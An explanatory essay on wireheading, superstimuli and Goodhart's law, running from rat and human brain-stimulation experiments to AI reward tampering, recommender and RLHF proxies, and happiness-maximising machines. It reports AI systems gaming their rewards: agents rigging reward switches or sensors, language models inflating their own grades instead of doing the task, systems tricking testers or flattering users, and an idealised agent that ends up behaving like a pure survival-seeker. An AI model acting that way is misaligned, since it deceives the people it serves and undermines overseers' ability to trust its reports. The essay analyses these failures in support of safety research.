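# Wireheading and superstimuli: how systems built to satisfy people can end up harming them

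## What are wireheading and superstimuli?

Wireheading means raising a reward signal by acting on the mechanism that produces it, without supplying what the signal normally responds to. The standard example is an animal that can press a switch to stimulate its own brain through a wire. A superstimulus works through the senses. It triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimulus does, often without the benefit that the natural stimulus brings. Both ideas are older than modern AI. They matter for AI because much software now learns what to show or say to people from signs of satisfaction, such as clicks and ratings, and those signs can rise when the person has gained nothing.

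### Electrodes in rats and people

The experiments behind wireheading started with a lucky observation at McGill University in Montreal. The psychologist James Olds had implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and was using a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current as it moved around an open enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst.

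In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) moved the test into a box with a lever. For three hours each press sent current to the electrode, and then for 30 minutes the lever did nothing. They scored each rat by the share of 30-second intervals in which it pressed at least once (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, scored 75 to 92 per cent with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off, according to the results table in SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at a few the rats avoided it.

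Olds (1958) later reported very high rates in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. A rat pressed an unconnected pedal about 25 times in its first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding electrode, the rate ranged from around 200 an hour in the front of the forebrain to about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and reached 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. By contrast, a rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in a single daily hour but only 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day, which looks like ordinary satiation.

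Olds worried that the lever-pressing might be a kind of tic caused by being in a small box, so he made the rats work for the current in other ways. They learned to run a maze to reach it. By the fourth day, they ran the first trial of the day, before they had felt any current that day, in about 12 seconds, down from more than 100 on the first day. They also crossed an electrified grid to get from one lever to another, and accepted far more painful shocks to the feet than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal.

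In some experiments, rats gave up food for electrical stimulation of the brain. In a 1956 article, reposted on HedWeb as *James Olds*, Olds described a hungry rat that stopped for stimulation on its way to food and never got there. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave rats one bar for food and another for current during a limited daily session. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed for current at the expense of food, to the point of starvation. Popular versions of the story usually leave out the limited session, which matters because an animal with food available all day has many more chances to stop and eat. A later safety study, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015), ran current through the same reward tract for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at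 first, then stabilised and gained. The paper presents this as refuting the old belief that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. That seems too strong, because the experimenters controlled the current and the rats never had to choose between it and food, but the result does suggest that the current alone does not abolish appetite.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, gave human patients similar switches from the early 1960s. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he described two of these patients and noted that patients would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. His best-known patient, whom he treated later, was a depressed 24-year-old known as B-19, whose homosexuality Heath was also trying to "cure". B-19 pressed the switch about 1,500 times in one three-hour session. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found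 in the Brain* quotes Heath as saying the patient felt "pleasure, alertness, and warmth", and adds that B-19 protested vigorously when the session ended.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose electrode, implanted in the right thalamus to relieve chronic pain, also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged for limits on her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back. Over two years, the self-stimulation caused attacks of anxiety and left her almost completely inactive. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes the report at length.

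### Wanting and liking

Most psychologists of the 1950s concluded that the current must have felt wonderful. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) explains that they equated reinforcement (whatever makes an animal repeat an act) with reward, and reward with pleasure. When researchers later linked lever-pressing to dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain's reward circuits, many believed that dopamine produced pleasure.

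Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, also believed that dopamine produces pleasure until his own experiments contradicted it. To test the idea, he needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on effort, so he used facial expressions. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine produced the pleasure, destroying the dopamine system should have weakened the lip-licking. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, yet reacted normally to a sweet solution in the mouth. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without increasing the signs that they liked it.

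Berridge calls the first component "wanting", with quotation marks, and the second "liking". "Wanting" is a pull towards a reward, often triggered by a cue. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* distinguishes it from ordinary wanting, in which a person has a goal in mind and expects some act to achieve it. "Liking" is the pleasure of having the reward, and it seems to depend on small sites that Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* calls "hedonic hotspots".

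Studies of people support the same conclusion. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, rated sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people did, even when they were apathetic about getting them. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's reported desire for a reward but not their reported pleasure in it. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline and another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They pressed the cocaine button more, yet insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally.

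*Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* (2024) reports that later work reinterpreted electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus in the same terms, as "wanting" that need not bring pleasure. So compulsive self-stimulation does not prove great pleasure. This would help explain how Portenoy's patient could sincerely ask for less access and still be unable to stop turning the dial.

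Her case report does describe the sensation as pleasurable, though, and Heath said the same of B-19. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a forum post that surveys this literature, concludes that the electrodes mostly caused wanting but allows a few exceptions. There is also disagreement about how far the split between wanting and pleasure extends into ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) holds that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that departures from this are mostly caused by artificial interference or by conditions such as addiction. On that view, how often someone chooses a thing is usually decent evidence that they enjoy it, but poor evidence when something has interfered with how they choose. Researchers have begun to look for the same split in chatbot users. Whether an electrode that did deliver great pleasure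 would make for a good life is a separate, philosophical question.

### Supernormal stimuli

The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen used painted dummies to show that an animal's response can be misdirected without brain surgery, and he described several cases in *The Study of Instinct* (1951). If an oystercatcher, a shore bird, can choose between its own egg and a dummy many times larger, it will try to brood the dummy, even though it can barely climb on top.

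Superstimuli can arise by accident, as they did for an Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of this species were trying to mate with beer bottles discarded by the roadside in Western Australia. The females are large, brown and shiny, with dimpled wing cases. The bottles were larger, browner and shinier, with a band of small bumps near the base that caught the light in a similar way. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on the ground, two of them attracted beetles within half an hour. The males left only when someone pulled them off, and one kept trying to mate while ants attacked it.

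An animal cannot directly perceive whether an egg is healthy or a female is fertile, so it responds to cues that go along with these traits, such as size, colour or gloss. Natural selection could shape this response only through objects that the animal's ancestors met. No oystercatcher ever laid an egg the size of a football, so a bird that preferred the bigger egg did at least as well as one with a more careful rule about size, and selection did not correct the preference beyond the normal range. A new object that has more of the cue than any natural one can therefore trigger a stronger response, even if it has none of what the cue used to indicate.

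Learned responses have the same weakness. A child learns that praise tends to follow good work, and so comes to feel that being praised means having done well. Praise from someone who gives it regardless of the work's quality will still produce that feeling, at least for a while.

There is no sharp line between wireheading and superstimuli. The beetle's nervous system responds normally to a misleading object, whereas the electrode bypasses the senses and stimulates the reward circuit directly. Addictive drugs are closer to the electrode because they act chemically on the reward system, but people also come to crave the sight and setting of drug use, which they perceive through their senses.

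### From Larry Niven to machine learning

The word "wireheading" comes from fiction. In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) and his later stories in the same setting, a wirehead is someone with an implant that sends current to the brain's pleasure centre. Wireheads usually die of self-neglect. Niven had in mind the version of the rat experiments in which the animals press a lever until they starve.

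AI researchers borrowed the word for a different problem. In *Utility Function Security in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asked what the machine equivalent of the neuroscientific idea would be. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, in which a program receives a number, the reward, after it acts, and training adjusts the program to collect more reward. If the program can reach the sensor, file or person that supplies the number, it may learn that interfering there brings more reward than doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot that receives reward whenever its camera sees no dirt could cover the lens.

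That is wireheading of the agent, also called reward tampering, in which the system raises its own reward by interfering with how someone measures or delivers it. In wireheading of the person, the reward, pleasure or approval that rises is human. Portenoy's patient did this to herself, and a machine might do it to someone else. Discussions that just say "wireheading" often shift between the two meanings, but the remedies differ. Securing the file that stores a machine's reward, for example, does nothing for a person who controls her own stimulation. The two can coincide when a machine's reward is a person's approval, because the person is then part of the measuring equipment, and acting on the person is one way to interfere with it.

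### Systems that learn from approval

Such machines are now common. Their designers would like to give people what is good for them, or at least what they want, but can't measure either directly. They instead use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about.

A recommender system is software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees next. Its usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. A typical system predicts how likely the person is to click on each candidate item and how long they will stay. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds the results and shows the items with the highest totals. Suppose a click counts for 1 point and a minute of viewing for 0.1. A video with a 20 per cent chance of a click and three expected minutes scores 0.2 + 0.3 =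 0.5. Another with a 10 per cent chance and eight expected minutes scores 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, so the system shows it first. The system then uses data on what the person does to make its next predictions.

Chatbots learn from approval in a different way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Since nobody can rate the millions of answers that training requires, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. It gives each answer a score *r*, and training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

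P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If A leads by one point, about 73 per cent of judgements should favour it, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent should. In the last stage, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The formula contains no term for whether an answer is true or good for the person, so those qualities affect the score only to the extent that they influence the people who compare answers.

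Both kinds of system can arise without anyone intending to exploit people. Imagine a meal-kit company that lets software adjust its recipes with the sole aim of pleasing customers, who rate each dinner in an app as they finish it. Every week the software sends slightly different versions to different households and keeps whichever scored better. People respond strongly to sugar, salt and fat, which were hard to come by for most of human history, so versions with a little more of them tend to score better. After a year the tomato sauce has twice the sugar and the portion of greens has shrunk by half, though nobody at the company decided on either change. The ratings are honest, and customers do enjoy their dinners more. But the app only collects ratings at the end of the meal. If asked on a different day how they would like to eat, many customers would describe something closer to the original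 recipes.

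## Where between the world and the recorded reward can optimisation go wrong?

A meal-kit customer eats a dinner and finds it more or less pleasant. They judge it and tap a rating, the app stores the rating, and the stored ratings become the score that the software optimises. The general chain runs from what happens to a person, to their experience, to their judgement or behaviour, to the recorded measure, and finally to the system's reward. The company mostly cares about the early stages, but the software has access only to the late ones.

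A change at any stage can raise the final score, and the failures defined so far differ mainly in where that change happens.

| Where the change happens | Failure | How it could happen at the meal-kit company |
|---|---|---|
| Between the event and the experience | Superstimulus | Extra sugar makes the sauce taste better without making it more nourishing |
| In the experience itself | Wireheading of the person | A drug in the sauce leaves diners contented whatever they ate |
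| Between the experience and the judgement | Preference change | After a year of sweet sauces, customers find plain vegetables dull and mark them down |
| Between the judgement and the record | Corrupted measurement | The app stores every skipped rating as five stars |
| Between the record and the reward | Wireheading of the agent | The software overwrites the average that it receives as its reward |

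The last two rows overlap. A bug in the app counts as corrupted measurement, but if the software causes the bug and gains from it, it also counts as wireheading of the agent.

An engineer checking the database might notice the skipped ratings or the overwritten average, but the failures in the first three rows leave no false records. To detect them, the company would have to measure something other than ratings, such as what people eat over a month.

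### Barometers and domes

Some cases are hard to place. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines an AI that controls the weather and receives reward for raising air pressure. It could rewrite its internal reward counter, interfere with the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what to send down the wire. It could also take over the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each one and pump in air. Armstrong calls all of these wireheading. But if the AI filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really would rise, with terrible results for the people who wanted better weather. Armstrong counts this as a failure to do what people intended, but not as wireheading.

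His definition depends on the size of what the AI manipulates. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the intended goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that people use to measure the goal, so that the channel stops measuring it. The domes show that "narrow" has no exact limit. They could grow and merge until a single dome covered the planet, and by then the AI would have raised the planet's air pressure. A commenter under the post objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead a machine to build medium-sized domes, so the unclear cases may be rarer than the thought experiment suggests.

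Whether an AI's behaviour counts as wireheading also depends on what people want. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), Armstrong describes an AI that is rewarded when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading unless the tester is a meddlesome inspector whom the developers want to get rid of, in which case the trick is what they wanted from the AI.

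A similar series for a person is harder to sort. Suppose a chatbot's reward is how contented its user reports being. It could alter the stored report, trick him into pressing the wrong button, flatter him, persuade him to expect less from life, or help him get out of debt. Altering the report is wireheading and helping with the debt is not, but flattery is less clear. His contentment is only one part of his life, yet he wants it for its own sake, whereas nobody wants a high barometer reading for its own sake. Whether raising his contentment directly counts as a failure therefore depends partly on what makes a life go well.

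### When tampering pays

Theory is more exact at the machine's end of the chain. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and an agent's sensors, which the agent can program to replace any input from the world. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it.

The first is a reinforcement learner. Its reward arrives through its sensors as a number between 0 and 1, so it can set the box to deliver 1 at every step. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box being there, and *r* the average reward it expects in that case if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), because even in a world without a box the reward cannot exceed 1. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

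P > 1 / (2 − r).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91 per cent sure.

Two of the other agents also use the box. One pursues a goal defined by what its sensors show, so it can set the box to show that the goal has been achieved. The other tries to predict its next observation, which is easy if the box keeps showing the same one. The fourth agent seeks knowledge and has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself.

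Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the reinforcement learner's box an exact analogue of the lever in Olds and Milner's experiment. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, the agent can fake only its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else, which it may need. When they also allowed the environment to alter the agent's code, they found that under certain conditions the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It already receives the maximum reward at every step, so it can get more only by lasting longer. However, these agents need unlimited computing power, and the results describe what an ideal reward maximiser would do, which may be quite different from what any real program does.

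In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove that tampering beats honest work if tampering brings the maximum reward and is possible at every step, and honest work brings less than the maximum on average. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.8 per step and tampering earns 1. An agent that works honestly for one step loses at least 0.2, and it can't make up the loss later because it could already have been earning the maximum at every later step. This holds however much weight the agent gives to the future. The argument fails if tampering is risky, temporary or likely to get the agent switched off, and designers can try to make it all three.

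Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between an agent tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, and tampering with the information that goes into that function. An agent has a reason to do either if it can and if doing so raises the reward it observes. It has no such reason if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every situation.

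Their example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. Walking over a square that represents the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch rewards between −1 and +1, one for rocks and one for diamonds. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set both rewards to +1 and push everything into the goal area.

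One repair is to make the agent evaluate its plans with the reward function it has now, so that it gains nothing by acquiring a more generous one. But if the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues instead propose an agent that plans on the false assumption that its present reward function will govern all its future actions. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user or look for the switches, so it collects diamonds as intended. The argument assumes that the reward function does not itself affect the world, which may not hold if, for example, other people can see it and react to it.

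Tampering with the information is like taping pictures of diamonds over a camera lens. If the agent also navigates by that camera, the pictures blind it, which gives it some reason to stop. If the reward function has a separate camera, that reason disappears. Systems that learn from approval also lack that reason. A chatbot that misleads a user about the quality of an answer changes what the user sees but loses no information of its own. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes". They say that if this is true and the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, present-day systems are already tampering.

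Hibbard's solution is to define an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world, so that false sensor readings do not count as success. He compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. He values his health and his wife, and his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing them if he became an addict. Armstrong's *Superintelligence and wireheading* raises the worry that one component of such an agent, such as the part that picks the highest-rated plan, could learn to manipulate the part that rates the plans. A commenter on the post asks why anyone would train the component to raise future ratings when its job is to make the current decision well. That seems a fair answer if designers choose what each part learns, but a weaker one if the system is trained as a whole.

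### Rewards that an agent cannot check

An agent may also receive false rewards without doing anything to falsify them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits when it steps into the shower and gives the maximum reading. They model this by giving each situation *s* a true reward *r* and an observed reward *C*(*s*, *r*), where *C* represents any distortion in that situation. In the shower, the observed reward is 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is.

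Without further assumptions, even a cleverer robot could not work out that the reward it observes in the shower is false. If it distrusted that reward and baked cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the false one. For any world, one can describe a mirror world in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the distortion hides the change, so that the robot observes the same rewards in both. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Its worst-case shortfall, compared with an agent that knew the true rewards, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible robot.

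Assuming that only a few situations are corrupt may not help much. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds in which the agent can move about freely, good situations are plentiful and at most two readings are false. Even an agent that treats the readings merely as evidence of the true reward can settle in the worst situation, because the same readings also fit a world in which the situation it chooses is the worst. With ten situations of uncertain reliability, its average loss per step approaches 0.9 out of a possible 1.

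The problem is that the robot learns about the shower only while standing in it. If it can also learn about the shower from other situations, it can check what it observes in the shower. Suppose at most two situations distort what the robot observes, and it can learn the shower's value from five situations. At least three of the five reports are then correct, so a majority vote gives the right answer. People's occasional careful evaluations, made outside the situation they are judging, can provide this kind of check.

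The meal-kit company could do something similar by asking about Tuesday's dinner on Thursday, when the taste of the sugar has faded. But this method assumes that the distortion stays in the situation where it arose. Everitt and colleagues consider that plausible for faulty sensors, but say that errors in human judgement probably need different assumptions. If a year of sweet sauces has changed what a customer likes, that will affect Thursday's answer too.

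### A language model that grades itself

Developers increasingly have language models criticise or score their own answers during training. Africa and Ting tested what happens when the grade a model gives its own answer becomes its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the second condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third condition, the model's own grade was used as the reward.

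On summaries, Llama's reward in the third condition rose to about 0.95, while the external score of its work stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average external score. When the grade was the reward, inflation was about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews.

The incentive accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on summaries, because inflation was already about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Even the 0.55 may exaggerate the models' overconfidence. The external score was ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording with a reference summary, so a good one-sentence summary can score low if it uses different words. On film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, self-grades that earned nothing were close to the external score or below it.

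Llama mostly stopped doing the task when it could reward itself. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right, which suggests that a system can do useful work while tampering. That could make tampering harder to notice. But the experiment gave the models an easy way to tamper, and both are far smaller than the leading commercial models, so it is weak evidence about whether a larger model would look for a less obvious way.

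### Do trained systems pursue reward?

Nothing in that experiment requires Llama to want reward. It sometimes wrote a high grade, and training made high grades more likely. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used this distinction to make a general objection to the theory of tampering, which mostly assumes an agent that chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward. Turner argued that in ordinary training, reward is just a number that an algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computation came before it. The resulting program may have goals, but reward need not be one of them. A robot that received reward for putting rubbish in a bin might end up caring about rubbish and bins. If it never interfered with its reward during training, training never encouraged it to interfere.

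Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives a human example of the same gap. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though the drug would be very rewarding. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function to suit their goals. Byrnes argues that a machine that changes its rewards to protect goals its designers never intended is also dangerous, and its behaviour is harder to predict.

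Turner's objection undermines the claim that any capable agent will seize control of its reward. How much it helps in practice seems to depend on how easily a system comes across tampering during training. A model that writes its own grades will produce some high ones by chance, and training can reinforce those. Breaking into a protected file takes many steps that a system is unlikely to hit on by accident, although a system that could plan and understood how its reward was computed would not need to find them by chance.

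The objection does not apply to the earlier links in the chain, where the result depends on what the process rewards, whether or not anything in it wants the reward. The meal-kit software has no real goals, but keeping whichever recipe scored better is enough to double the sugar. The same selection would favour a drug in the sauce if someone included it among the variants, and dinners that people don't bother to rate if the app stored skipped ratings as five stars. If a recipe changed customers' tastes in a way that raised later scores, the selection would favour that recipe too, provided that the software gave it credit for those scores.

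### Machines built to make people happy

In the extreme case of wireheading the person, designers make human happiness a machine's purpose. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed building such a machine in two steps. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

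Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a superintelligence built this way could end up covering the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser at least as good as a human being, and no human being would mistake a molecular pattern for a happy person. In *Magical Categories* (2008) and the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell the two apart, but doubted that it would classify them as its designers wished. A molecular smiley face and the smile of someone with severe burns are both unusual cases, so knowing that a case is unusual does not settle whether it should count.

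On the chain, the smiley faces are a failure of measurement. Hibbard has a reasonable answer to that part of the problem, since better training examples and recognisers would exclude many false positives. But they would not rule out a machine that put electrodes in people's brains. Those people might smile, sound happy and feel happy, in which case even a perfect recogniser would correctly classify them as happy.

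The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this example in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the general problem "perverse instantiation", meaning that a machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin, and one told to make them happy implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. Bostrom adds that the machine may understand that its programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

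Hibbard's presentation notes, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, qualified his proposal. The machines would predict people's future happiness and quality of life, and would leave people alone when people wanted that. They would not use a single average, because a machine could raise it by killing unhappy people. These changes rule out some of the worst shortcuts. If "quality of life" means more than happiness, it could rule out the electrodes too, but a machine could then no longer learn all it needed from faces and voices. Making the happiness real would not be enough either. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, recall another example of Yudkowsky's, a universe in which a single happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of time. They think most people find it repulsive because it lacks variety and growth.

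In 2025, the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton made a proposal that resembles Hibbard's. They suggested that a user could ask an AI to improve their fitness, and that the system's reward could then depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Byrnes objects that a powerful system could raise its reward by strapping the step tracker to a paint shaker, drugging the user to sleep, or forcing them to exercise without end. The paint shaker corrupts the measurement, whereas the drug and the forced exercise act on the person. Silver and Sutton would also use users' reports of their own satisfaction to correct the reward function. Most users would complain about all three of Byrnes's examples, but the reports would help much less against a system that had learned to raise satisfaction directly, because its users would not complain.

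## Why can optimising a good measure of what people want make them worse off?

The meal-kit company's ratings were a good measure at first because, among its original recipes, the dinners that customers rated higher were mostly better. As the software revised the recipes, higher ratings increasingly just reflected more sugar.

Harm from optimising a good measure is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, in a paper about monetary policy. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording doesn't specify how much damage to expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak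 when further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Which version applies depends on why the measure fails.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms, which often occur together.

The regressional form occurs because an imperfect measure reflects both the goal and random error, so choosing the highest scores favours lucky errors as well as real quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the team will probably play less well than you would expect from its height.

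In the extremal form, optimisation leads outside the range in which people observed the link between measure and goal. The link may fail there because the rule they learned was a simplification that was accurate enough only inside that range. The relationship itself may also change outside the range, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge can handle and the gauge reads too low.

The causal form arises when someone changes the measure, or something that leads to it, instead of selecting by it. Marks normally reflect what pupils have learned, but a teacher can raise them by altering them, without teaching the pupils more. This can happen without any mistake about the world, since the teacher may know exactly how marks relate to learning.

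The adversarial form involves other people with their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss superstimuli or wireheading, but both fit their scheme. A superstimulus, such as the oystercatcher's giant dummy egg, is mainly an example of the extremal form, because it lies outside the range of egg sizes in which the bird's response worked well.

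Wireheading is mainly a case of the causal form. An electrode acts partway along the chain from event to approval, so the person's approval is no longer evidence of whether something good happened.

### Picking the best of many

A numerical example illustrates the regressional form. Suppose that a system picks the highest-scoring of many options, and that each option's score is its true value to the person plus an independent error. True value and error both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

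| Number of options | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value of the best option available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Value and error vary by the same amount here, so on average half of any score is value and half is error. More generally, when both have an average of zero and follow a bell curve, the expected true value of an option with score *m* is

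m × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

The true value of the winner of 10,000 is only half its score, so it will disappoint anyone who took the score at face value. But it is still better than the winner of 100, so searching harder has helped. Noise of this kind leaves people with less than they expected without making them worse off than they were before. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the scores in advance.

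### When a few errors are enormous

Errors that follow a bell curve are rarely huge. Suppose instead that one option in every 1,000 also has a measurement fault, which adds anything from 0 to 1,000 points to its score regardless of its true value. Among 100 options, there is about a 10 per cent chance of finding a faulty one. A faulty option almost certainly wins if there is one, and its true value is 0 on average, so the winner's expected true value falls from 1.8 to 1.6. Among 10,000 options, there are usually about ten faulty ones, and the one with the biggest fault wins. Its expected true value is about 0, so searching 100 times as many options loses nearly everything the smaller search gained.

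Something similar happens when male jewel beetles mistake beer bottles for females. A male that approaches the most promising object nearby will usually find a female. But a bottle, though rare, attracts him more than any female does, for reasons unrelated to fertility. The more ground he covers, the more likely he is to come across a bottle and try to mate with it.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the faulty-measurement example, assuming that errors are independent of true value. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the expected true value of what the system accepts falls back to the average of all the options as the system keeps raising the minimum score it accepts. If the errors have light enough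 tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising.

Falling back to the average leaves people no worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Optimisation can do worse than that only if bad options have some advantage in scoring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but the errors for the worst options have the heaviest tails. Terrible options then increasingly get the top scores, and the expected true value falls without limit. Something similar could happen in a shop where the most dangerous products also had the most erratic reviews.

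When a measure's errors have very heavy tails, it may be a poor guide to the very best options even if it correlates closely with the goal across all of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be in this case. If ρ is the correlation across all the options, keeping a smaller share of them than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

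Most of these results assume that error and true value are independent, which is often unrealistic. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that dependence does not change the kind of effect when error and true value both have light tails. It also gives an example with heavy-tailed errors in which too much optimisation does harm.

Much therefore depends on how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models of the kind that developers use to train chatbots. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot, and the distributions of scores were mostly close to a bell curve, though one test on random text was ambiguous. An algorithm that searched for high-scoring texts found only modest scores, on texts that the chatbot would almost never write. These results are some reassurance about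 those two models, both small by current standards, but little evidence about measures such as clicks or sales. The researchers warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere.

### What the measure leaves out

Optimising even a perfectly accurate measure can lead to harm if the measure omits something that competes with what it measures for the same resources. For example, a meal-kit box holds a fixed amount of food, so if ratings capture taste but not nutrition, sauce will displace greens.

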